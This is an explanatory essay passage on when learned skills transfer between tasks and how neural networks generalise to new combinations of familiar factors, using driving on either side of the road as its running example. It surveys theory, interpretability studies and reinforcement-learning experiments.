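Even when λ is small, a system trained only in France may be unable to drive in Britain. During its training the new input always had the value "right", so the French data cannot distinguish rules that differ only when the value is "left". The divergence rises to 2, as it did with the bonnet. Adding the input has turned a change in the correct response into a change in the inputs, which the engineers can handle by collecting training data in both countries. They could also restrict the class to rules that treat a left-hand road as the mirror image of a right-hand one. What the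 system learned in France would then determine what it does in Britain, and d would be zero if British roads exactly mirrored French ones.

There is some indirect evidence that it matters whether a learner receives the relevant factors as inputs. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that image-generating models perform less well on new combinations when their training omits some of the factors behind each image or describes them only coarsely.

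Measuring λ is harder than defining it, because it requires correct answers from the target task. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these answers to estimate λ accurately would not need the source task. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. This assumption is risky for driving. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), removing the difference between the inputs may not be enough when λ is large. For example, a car trained in France would still drive on the right in Britain, even if engineers processed the British images to look exactly like French ones.

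### Different rules that use the same features

λ tells us whether two tasks pose an identical subproblem, but it can't distinguish an overlapping subproblem from an unrelated one. No single rule without information about the side of traffic can keep left in Dover and right in Calais. Yet a driver who can find the edge of the road, judge the width of a lane and spot oncoming cars has already learned most of what either place requires.

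Jonathan Baxter (2000) analysed this kind of overlap in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. In the simplest version, the rule for each task has two stages. The first turns the raw input into useful features and is common to all the tasks. The second is small and specific to one task. If a learner trains on n tasks together, the number of examples that it needs for each is of the order of

m = a + b/n,

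where a is the cost of learning the second stage and b is the cost of learning the shared one. Suppose that a is 100 and b is 10,000 (both numbers are invented). A single task then needs 10,100 examples. Ten tasks together need 1,100 each, and a hundred tasks need 200 each. Once the features are in place, a further task of the same kind needs about 100. The number never falls below a, because the learner always has to find out what is particular to the task.

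Baxter's result requires that a good common representation exists and that the training tasks are a fair sample of those to come. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, make the second condition more specific by requiring the training tasks to be diverse enough that together they use all the features a new task might need. For example, a hundred different motorway tasks would not teach a system to recognise a pedestrian crossing.

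Training on several tasks does harm when it forces the learner to compromise. Ben-David and colleagues calculated when this happens for a learner that has to use one rule for both source and target. The learner minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two tasks, and their theory gives the weights that minimise an upper bound on its target error. For a class of rules and a distance between tasks typical of their product reviews, the best weight for the source examples was zero once there were more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples there were. The source examples pull the learner towards a slightly wrong rule, and with that many target examples it can do better without them.

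This calculation minimises a bound that is much higher than the real error. Still, when Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on clothing reviews together with reviews of other products, the actual errors rose and fell with the weights in much the same way as the bound. Giving each task its own second stage makes a compromise less necessary, because only the features have to suit every task. A compromise is still needed if the tasks need different features and the network has room for only some of them.

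### Six factors with five values each

Driving conditions are combinations of many factors. Suppose there are six (weather, light, road surface, road layout, traffic density and the load in the car), each with five values, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 conditions. Suppose also that the learner has to predict one number for each condition, such as the safe distance to the car ahead. How much it has to learn depends on how the effects of the factors combine.

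| How the effects combine | Numbers to learn | Conditions that suffice for training |
|---|---|---|
| They simply add | 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 | A baseline, and every condition that differs from it in one factor |
| They add, with a correction for each pair of values | 25 + 15 × 16 = 265 | The same 25, and every condition that differs from the baseline in two factors |
| In any way at all | 5⁶ = 15,625 | All of them |

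In the additive case, the learner needs the distance for a baseline condition, such as a clear day on a dry, straight, quiet road with an empty car. Each factor has four other values, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If heavy rain adds 12 metres and darkness adds 8, heavy rain in darkness adds 20, so the learner never has to experience the two together.

The sum may be wrong, perhaps because wet roads reflect headlights and make it harder to see. The learner then needs a correction for rain combined with darkness. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair needs 4 × 4 = 16 corrections, which brings the total to 265. If the effects can combine in any way, the learner can't predict one condition from the others and has to visit all 15,625. These figures assume exact measurements. If the measurements are noisy, the learner would have to visit the same conditions repeatedly.

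The choice of conditions matters as well as their number. Five conditions are enough to include all thirty values once, but if heavy rain always comes with darkness, nobody can tell which of them requires the extra distance. With 25 well-chosen conditions, called an orthogonal array, every possible pair of values appears exactly once. This is still too few to work out all the corrections, because 25 measurements can't determine 265 unknown numbers. Each pair appears with only one setting of the other four factors, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

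Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an array of this kind in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. A robot trained on 16 tasks that included every object-container, object-button and container-button pair once succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48. One trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of its attempts overall. With only four training tasks, which included each object, container and button once, the success rate on new tasks was below 1%.

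The three steps of the robot's task were independent, since the choice of button doesn't affect how to pick up an object. By the counting used above, three factors with four values each would need 37 numbers if every pair interacted, and 16 tasks are too few to determine them. The experiment is therefore evidence that a learner can learn from few combinations when its subtasks hardly interact. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may require the training set to cover combinations of more than two factors.

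Most real tasks probably lie between the rows of the table, with some factors interacting and others not. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition for generalising in these cases. A model can handle a new combination if, for each part of the process that produces it, the model has already seen the inputs to that part together. For example, a model can depict a peacock eating rice if it has learned from examples of chickens how a bird eats rice. The fewer inputs each part has, the more new combinations the model can handle. In the driving example, if only three of the 15 pairs of factors interact, the total falls from 265 to 25 + 3 × 16 = 73. The designer still has to identify those three pairs, or collect enough data for the learner to identify them.

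### Proofs about new combinations

Success on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. The additive case offers the simplest proof that it can occur. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water and land. The training pictures include no waterbirds on land, but the missing group is a sum of the other three:

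waterbird on land = waterbird on water − landbird on water + landbird on land.

The terms being added here measure how well a picture fits each attribute. Mahajan and colleagues proved that if pictures arise in this additive way, a classifier of the same form can handle every combination that such sums can reach, but can't be relied on for any others. By the same arithmetic, 25 conditions are enough for the learner in the driving example to handle all 15,625.

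Parts often combine in ways more complicated than addition. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied pictures of two simple shapes, one of which can hide part of the other. They proved that a model will be correct on new combinations under these conditions:

1. The model processes each part separately and combines the results in the same way as the process that produced the data.
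2. Every value of each part that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
3. For each value of one part, the other parts vary enough to reveal its whole effect. If a square always covers the same corner of a triangle, the model can't learn what that corner looks like.
4. The model reproduces the training data perfectly, and some technical requirements hold, mainly that the functions involved are smooth.

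They tested the theorem by training models on pictures in which one shape varied while the other stayed at, or near, a standard setting. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for a model that always produces the average picture. A model with built-in handling of overlapping shapes scored 0.95 over all combinations. A single network of similar size scored −0.50, but 0.93 when trained on a random sample of all combinations. The single network could therefore draw the pictures, but the limited training set did not require it to treat the two shapes as separate.

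The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one of the models succeeded without meeting the third. For driving, the first is the hardest to meet, because nobody has written down how fog, a junction and a cyclist combine to determine what a car should do. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover cases where the model has to learn how the parts combine, as it does in fields such as language.

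Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, examined learners with no such built-in knowledge. They studied kernel models, which are simplified mathematical stand-ins for neural networks. For a new combination, these models can only add up values for the individual parts and for any smaller combinations that occurred in training. In one of their tasks, a context determines which of two features gives the right answer, much as the side of the road that traffic uses determines where a driver should look first. A kernel model can solve new cases if its training included each feature in each context, even if those two features never appeared together. By analogy, a driver or a driving system would have to practise roundabouts in left-hand traffic, but not in every kind of weather. Even then, success isn't certain, because the models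 sometimes partly memorised their training examples or relied on accidental correlations in them.

Other proofs concern how a network represents its inputs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) considered pictures with two properties, such as shape and colour. They proved that if a network represents each picture as the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, then two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough for a classifier to get all the others right. However, the networks they trained from scratch developed a strongly additive representation only when training covered more than about three-quarters of all combinations. More pictures of the same few combinations did not solve the problem. So a learner may be able to generalise from few combinations only because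 it has already seen many.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, proved that a network cannot succeed without an additive representation, under fairly strict assumptions. The proof assumes that each factor has two values, that a simple linear classifier reads the answers from the representation, and that training on any acceptable set of combinations leads to the same predictions. Under these assumptions, the vectors for different factors must also be at right angles. Large vision models partly fit this description, scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfectly additive.

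Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization. The network's computation must match the real structure of the task, and each component must carry all the information it needs from the training data and nothing redundant. To check this for driving, we would have to know the real structure of driving, which a measure of overlap was supposed to help us discover.

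### What practical measures miss

The most direct measure is transfer gain, the improvement on the target task that comes from training on the source task first. Singley and Anderson's percentage for text editors is one version. Transfer gain measures something users of a system care about, but it depends on the learner and on how much the learner practises the target task. With enough of that practice the gain disappears, even though the overlap between the tasks hasn't changed. A gain also doesn't identify what the tasks share, since it may come partly from general practice, as it did with the lists of syllables.

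An easier method compares only the inputs. Researchers mix unlabelled examples from both tasks and train a classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the further apart the tasks are by this measure. Ben-David and colleagues used this method on reviews of several kinds of product. The further a product was from clothing, the worse a classifier trained on its reviews did on clothing reviews. But the score gives no information about λ. A classifier could tell French streets from British ones by their number plates alone, so the score could be just as high if Britain drove on the right.

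Researchers can also compare the internal representations of two trained networks. One common score, centred kernel alignment, measures whether two networks given the same inputs represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Driving networks trained in France and Britain might score very highly because both have to represent lanes, cars and pedestrians, yet they would steer to opposite sides of the road. A network may also represent information without being able to use it on new cases. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues (2025), networks trained on a moderate range of combinations represented shape and colour well enough for a separate classifier, trained on all combinations, to identify them perfectly, but the networks' own answers for unseen combinations were right only 60 to 80% of the time.

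In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) made the best-known map of transfer between tasks. They trained a network on each of 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and recognising objects. They then kept the first part of each network fixed and trained a small new part on top of it to perform another task. The map is directional, because task A may help with task B more than B helps with A. By using it to decide which tasks to learn from scratch, they could solve ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data that separate training would need, and with nearly the same performance.

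All the Taskonomy tasks used the same indoor pictures, so the map covers changes in the required response but not changes in the inputs. It also depends on the networks that the researchers chose. Because they trained a new final part for each target task, the map doesn't measure interference from previously learned responses. Driving on the right would probably appear on such a map as excellent preparation for driving on the left, since only the last step differs, even though the habit of keeping right makes that step dangerous for a driver who has just arrived in Britain.

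Two measurements together would better distinguish identical subproblems from overlapping ones: how well the old solution works on the new task before further training, and how much further training it needs compared with a learner starting from scratch. If the subproblem is identical and the learner has found a solution that works for both tasks, it should do well immediately. If the subproblems only overlap, it may do badly at first, or even worse than an untrained learner, and then catch up quickly.

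## Do neural networks learn shared subskills or separate solutions?

A network may do well on a new task from the start because it has one mechanism that works on both old and new cases, or because it has many narrow rules, some of which happen to cover the new cases. Both look like generalisation if we observe only the network's behaviour.

Addition is a simple example. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Someone who adds column by column can handle every pair with only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Someone else could memorise all 10,000 answers. A third learner might have partial rules, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5" and "a number around 36 plus a number around 60 makes about 96". Neither rule alone gives the answer to 36 + 59, but together they do, because 95 is the only number near 96 that ends in 5.

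### How to tell the two apart

The learner that uses column addition and the one with enough partial rules could both get full marks on sums they had never practised, so the score doesn't distinguish them, but altering the task can. In base 9, column addition still works if the learner carries at nine instead of ten, but a rule about numbers ending in 6 and 9 is useless. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave language models altered tasks of this kind, including addition in base 9. The models did consistently worse than on the familiar versions, but not so badly as to suggest that they had no general skill.

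A test may also be too easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore compare longer continuations instead of single moves. For taxi routes, their *compression* test checks whether a model allows the same further turns after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. Their *distinction* test checks whether it allows different turns when the intersections or destinations differ.

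Researchers can also inspect the network's internal activity. Because the network may not use the information they find there, they change the activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that such interventions are needed because two networks can give the same answers on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone interferes with how they produce those answers.

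### Components that several tasks use

The clearest evidence of reuse comes from two tasks that look unrelated. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied both in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. In the first, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model must name "Matthew". In the second, the text lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one.

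The researchers traced the computation through the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a text, replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They started with the heads that affected the answer directly, then worked backwards to the heads that influenced those.

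They then kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in the two sets combined, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred twice, and later heads use this to control which word the model copies. The repeated "Robert" is a name to avoid, whereas the repeated "pencil" is the object whose colour the model should give. Most of the heads found in only one set work between detection and copying, where the model avoids or selects a word.

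This large overlap would mean little if every task used the same heads, but Merullo and colleagues point out that the heads other researchers had found for comparing numbers in a smaller GPT-2 had almost nothing in common with those for the names task. To test whether the heads do what they appear to do, Merullo and colleagues blocked the ones that gather information about the question from attending to it. Accuracy on colours fell to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way left accuracy at its original level of about 50%.

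The model initially got only 49.6% of the colour task correct. The heads that suppress wrong names were active in this task too, but they spread their signal across all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the task with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model therefore already had most of a good solution but was failing to use part of it, much like the people who had read the general's story and still could not solve the tumour problem.

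Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they suspected it needed a similar process, so 78% is not an estimate for tasks in general. They also say they have no exact way to measure overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a later study in which the circuit for names still worked on reworded texts but used additional connections, and warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

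Larger models reuse components too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. A blog review of the paper describes a feature that becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. It is active for 36 + 59, but also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. Finding a citation's year can require addition. For example, a journal that published its first annual volume in 1960 published its 36th in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The review gives no figures for how often the model uses the feature in such cases.

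*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The study searched 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of the training text and compared three simple kinds of mathematical problem with factual questions. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For mathematical problems of the same kind, a document that influenced one answer often influenced others in a similar way, and the most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

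We would expect this if the models had learned methods and not just answers. We can't infer from it what form a method takes inside the network, since worked examples could teach a general procedure or a set of partial rules. The similarity also holds between questions of the same kind, so it isn't evidence that the models use one method for all three.

Experiments with artificial training data separate method from content more clearly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models learn more from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train briefly on abstract sequences generated by simple procedures. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so factual knowledge can't explain the benefit. The early training probably does more than give models a generally better starting point, because *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures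 for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improved different abilities.

### Many local rules

Language models often do arithmetic in a way that resembles the learner with partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced simple sums to individual neurons and found that many of them respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron raises the scores of answers such as 5, 05 and 005. The researchers classified it under two rules, one about the digits of the result and one for results between 4 and 6. On this account, the model gives the right answer without a step-by-step procedure like those taught in schools, because several such rules raise that answer's score at once.

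This need not conflict with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. A rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 covers only a small part of addition, yet the model can use it for spreadsheets and citations. Whether a network has a "shared subskill" therefore depends on both how many cases within a task the component covers and how many tasks it is used in. Column addition is high on both measures and a memorised answer is low on both, while a partial rule can cover little of arithmetic and still be used in many tasks.

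Other networks seem to split up what could be a single component. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured when separate parts of the network handle one regularity, as if the network had learned left and right eyes as unrelated objects. It is entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the eyes also moves the mouth. The main evidence is a comparison of networks that draw the same picture. Networks developed through an open-ended search, with no fixed target, had far more orderly internal parts than networks trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

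The comparison shows that very different mechanisms can produce identical output. However, networks that draw a single picture differ greatly from language models, and training on millions of varied texts might push a network towards order in a way that training on one picture does not. The paper presents its claim about larger networks as a hypothesis.

The taxi models are a more detailed example of networks that pass the ordinary test and fail the altered one. Vafa and colleagues trained one model on shortest paths, one on random walks, and a third on "noisy" shortest paths, for which they randomly changed the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic. The table combines their results with those of Beckmann and colleagues, who examined the internals of the same three models. Each detour in the table is the legal turn that the model ranked lowest.

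| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in training | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score (best is 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (best is 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each move | 6% | 4% | 100% |
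| Intersections identifiable from internal activity with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

The three models are indistinguishable in the usual test. Without detours, the shortest-path model finds the shortest route for 97% of unseen pairs of origin and destination. The other tests clearly distinguish the shortest-path model from the random-walk model.

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path model's route invalid. Its training routes average about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each move, about 32% of routes that long would include at least one. At this detour rate, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points.

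Even so, this model had learned more than a list of routes. Beckmann and colleagues found an internal signal for the direction of the destination in all three models. By changing it, they could steer the taxi to within about 26 degrees of a chosen heading in the shortest-path model and 18 degrees in the random-walk model. The shortest-path model represented the general direction of the destination, which is a reusable subskill, but it did not reliably track the taxi's position. On familiar kinds of route, the direction signal and local regularities seem to have been enough to hide this failure.

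### Can networks combine skills they already have?

A network might reuse a component in many tasks and still be unable to combine it with others in a new order. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues broke problems down into the steps of an algorithm and the dependencies between them, and found that transformers' performance could decline as these dependencies became more complex. Researchers have since asked whether reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can teach networks to combine components in new orders.

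Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that could not have appeared in their model's earlier training. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the word order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on what each function does by itself. They then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. The test combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

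| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reward for correct answers on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions reached about 90% on them but could hardly solve problems that combined three, so knowing the individual functions was not enough. Training with rewards on pairs of functions worked, but imitation training on the same problems did not. The model trained with rewards also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although it had never had to combine more than two in training.

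The models also made different kinds of errors on three-function problems. Most failures of the other models came from ignoring the combination or misreading its structure. The model with rewards for pairs never ignored the combination, and its main weakness was mistakes within single functions. It seems to have learned combining functions as a separate skill.

As a further check, the researchers used Countdown, a number puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned its basic moves solved 17% of the three-number problems. After training on combinations of string functions, with no further training on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had learned to combine functions but not the basic moves of Countdown failed completely. The skill of combining transferred to the new task, but only helped a model that already knew the basic moves.

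The newest results conflict on whether rewards can create this ability or only extend it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others the starting value. They then rewarded the model for solving chains of three to five such problems, where each might depend on earlier answers. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included chains of two, but not at all if that training had included only separate problems, even though it had all the individual skills. The researchers note that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

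The length of the first chains may explain the difference. In both experiments the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that never gets a chain right has nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, and their model must already have been able to solve some of them, because they collected its correct solutions for it to imitate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three. Neither paper tests this explanation. A test would require rewarding chains of two in the arithmetic task.

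He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether training on single operations helps models with sequences of operations, and vice versa. The tasks involve data structures, such as a list where the model has to insert and delete items. Models trained on single operations often became better at those but gained little on sequences. Models trained on sequences did much better on sequences and about as well on single operations. The pattern held for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and was strongest when a task splits into branches whose results the model has to combine at the end. On those tasks, all the models were nearly perfect on single operations, but the scores of those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task as it grew longer.

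He and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will complete a sequence of twenty without error only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. The second is that the inputs change, because each operation in a sequence starts from the previous one's output, which may be unlike anything in training on single operations. Neither problem was serious for the robot that put objects in containers and pressed buttons, because its steps hardly affected one another.

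Whether models can combine skills also depends on the kind of combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but in most cases could not solve problems that required two together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, models learned to write programs that simulate combinations of box movements absent from training, such as a rotating box with a moving one. The share of correct programs rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70%. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two modules without a new idea, whereas a mathematical problem may require one. But success stayed near zero on programming problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

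The shape of a problem can affect performance even when the required skills stay the same. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped models solve puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training, so the models were reusing the smaller calculations. But they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak at trees that were heavy on the right. This pattern shows that they did not reuse the calculations equally well everywhere they were needed.

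### More parameters or more variety?

The taxi models give little support to the common hope that networks replace local rules with general mechanisms as they grow. The model trained on noisy shortest paths had seventeen times as many parameters and more than ten times as many training routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it handled detours no better.

The random-walk model may have succeeded partly because of its size. Beckmann and colleagues also report results for a smaller random-walk model, with 48 layers of width 384. Excluding the vocabulary, the number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. By this measure, the small model is the same size as the shortest-path model, which has 12 layers of width 768. Yet 99.7% of intersections could be identified from the small model's activity, compared with 12.7% for the shortest-path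 model. In a test with a 75% chance of a detour at each move, the small model reached the destination in 77.5% of rides, compared with 63.1% for the large random-walk model and none for the shortest-path model.

Random walks cover unusual turns and detours that shortest paths never include. This variety is the most likely cause of the difference, and Beckmann and colleagues also regard the training data as the most important factor. The experiments don't quite prove it, because the random-walk data included more routes as well as more varied ones.

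Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison using the board game Othello, with one model trained on championship games and another on artificially generated ones. Both did well on ordinary tests of legal moves. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the model trained on championship games failed at once, while the other still played almost entirely legal games. Good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so championship games contain only a narrow sample of them.

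Size may matter more for general language models. Vafa and colleagues tested several of them on logic puzzles about where three people are sitting, using compression and distinction tests like those for taxi routes. Llama 3 scored 0.57 on distinction with 70 billion parameters and 0.23 with 8 billion, but the compression scores were close, at 0.25 and 0.18. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which shows that a model can have perfect accuracy and still treat equivalent situations inconsistently. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores don't indicate what models can do now.

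Varied training also has limits, because the image networks that Uselis and colleagues studied developed an orderly representation only after training on most combinations. Varied training works when it makes a narrow rule fail. Adding a thousand more shortest routes through Manhattan would not make such a rule fail, because a rule that works on the first million routes would also work on the new ones.

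### Are enough local rules all that practice requires?

An engineer might reply that none of this matters as long as the system works. The shortest-path model would serve passengers well enough in a city without roadworks or wrong turns. People also rely on narrow habits, as Thorndike and Woodworth found when their participants learned to judge rectangles of one size but not another.

Results from reinforcement learning also support this reply. Before using rewards, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models to work forwards from the starting value, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do either at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting value. On problems longer than those in this first stage, training with rewards raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7% for models taught both methods, from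 57.0% to 58.3% for those taught only the forward method, and from 24.5% to 50.8% for those taught only the backward method. Most of the advantage of having both methods came from learning which to use for each problem. Separate solutions can therefore be very effective if the network chooses well among them.

But this works only if the collection contains a suitable method. The models with one method did not develop the other, even when rewards strongly favoured it. For driving, a collection could need a separate rule for each of the 15,625 conditions in the six-factor example, and practice in one condition would not help in another. An ordinary test doesn't show which conditions the collection fails to cover, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data.

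Reusing mechanisms also has a drawback, because a fault in one affects every task that depends on it. For example, interference within the random-walk taxi model's map makes the model lose track of its location. But correcting a shared mechanism can improve many cases at once. Merullo and colleagues nearly doubled accuracy on colours by adjusting four attention heads. With a thousand separate rules, someone has to find each faulty one, and repairing it may damage others if the rules are entangled.

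Whether local rules are enough depends largely on whether builders can list the conditions in which a system will be used. For a shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace, they can test almost everything that is likely to happen. They can't do this for a car meant for any public road, so the car has to keep working when its stored rules don't fit. Some theorems link this ability, under certain assumptions, to having a model of how the world works.

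## Does coping with unknown variation require a broad family of abilities?

The builders of a driving system can fail to foresee a condition in two ways. The condition may be a new value of a factor they listed, as when they trained the system in rain of up to 20 millimetres an hour and the car drives into a storm of 50. Or it may involve a factor they never listed, such as a student at a street corner wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. The engineers can prepare for heavier rain by collecting more data or extending a trend they already know (the harder it rains, the longer the safe distance). For an unlisted factor, they have no trend to extend and no reason to collect data.

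The T-shirt example comes from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years. He also gives an example that involves only familiar objects, since any large set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs. A person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. At the ordinary sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. When a worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the sign is turned to "slow". The correct response depends on whether the pole stands in the ground or in someone's hand, and few engineers would think of listing that as a factor.

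Designers can prepare a system by storing more solutions, each for particular conditions. They can also try to give it a broad family of abilities, such as judging grip, predicting what people will do and noticing that something is wrong, so that it can work out a response. The argument for the broad family is that nobody can store solutions for conditions they have not imagined. This argument is good only if such conditions are common or harmful enough to matter and nothing simpler deals with them.

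### Skill without generality

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts systems into levels by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle:

- *No generalisation.* Nothing is uncertain, as for a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation.
- *Local generalisation*, or robustness. The system handles new cases from a familiar source after seeing many examples from it. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs does this.
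- *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility. The system handles a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations that its makers could not have foreseen.
- *Extreme generalisation.* The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

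His examples of the broad level are a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen and a "level 5" self-driving car, which can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. In his terms, local generalisation deals with known unknowns and broad generalisation with unknown unknowns, such as the sign on the T-shirt.

Chollet warns against inferring a system's level of generalisation from how well it performs, because enough data can produce skill without generality. A program could store situations, each with the right action, and handle a new situation by taking the action stored with the most similar one. If a computer can generate unlimited examples, as it can for a video game, this program can master the task. But how far it can depart from its stored examples depends only on its measure of similarity, so it generalises no further after a billion examples than after a thousand.

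He considered this approach impractical for level 5 cars, citing research in which 30 million examples were not enough for a network to learn to drive by ordinary supervised learning. That judgement applied to the methods of the time. His example also weakens the case for breadth, because a car with dense enough stored examples could drive safely without any broad ability. Whether driving needs breadth therefore depends partly on how much of what happens on the road a finite set of examples can cover.

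### How much is still unseen?

Past observations can help estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that if n₁ species appear exactly once in a random sample of N animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N. He credited Alan Turing with the formula behind this result. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains it simply. If we leave out each animal in turn and look for its species among the rest, the species is missing only when that animal was its sole member in the sample, which happens in n₁ cases out of N.

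Suppose a driving system has recorded 10,000 events, such as a cyclist swerving or a lorry blocking the lane, and 150 kinds of event occur exactly once (the numbers are invented). The next event then has about a 150/10,000, or 1.5%, chance of being a new kind. If there is one event per 100 km, the car encounters a new kind about every 6,700 km. A private car might do so once or twice a year, but a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each cover 200 km a day would at first encounter about 30 new kinds daily.

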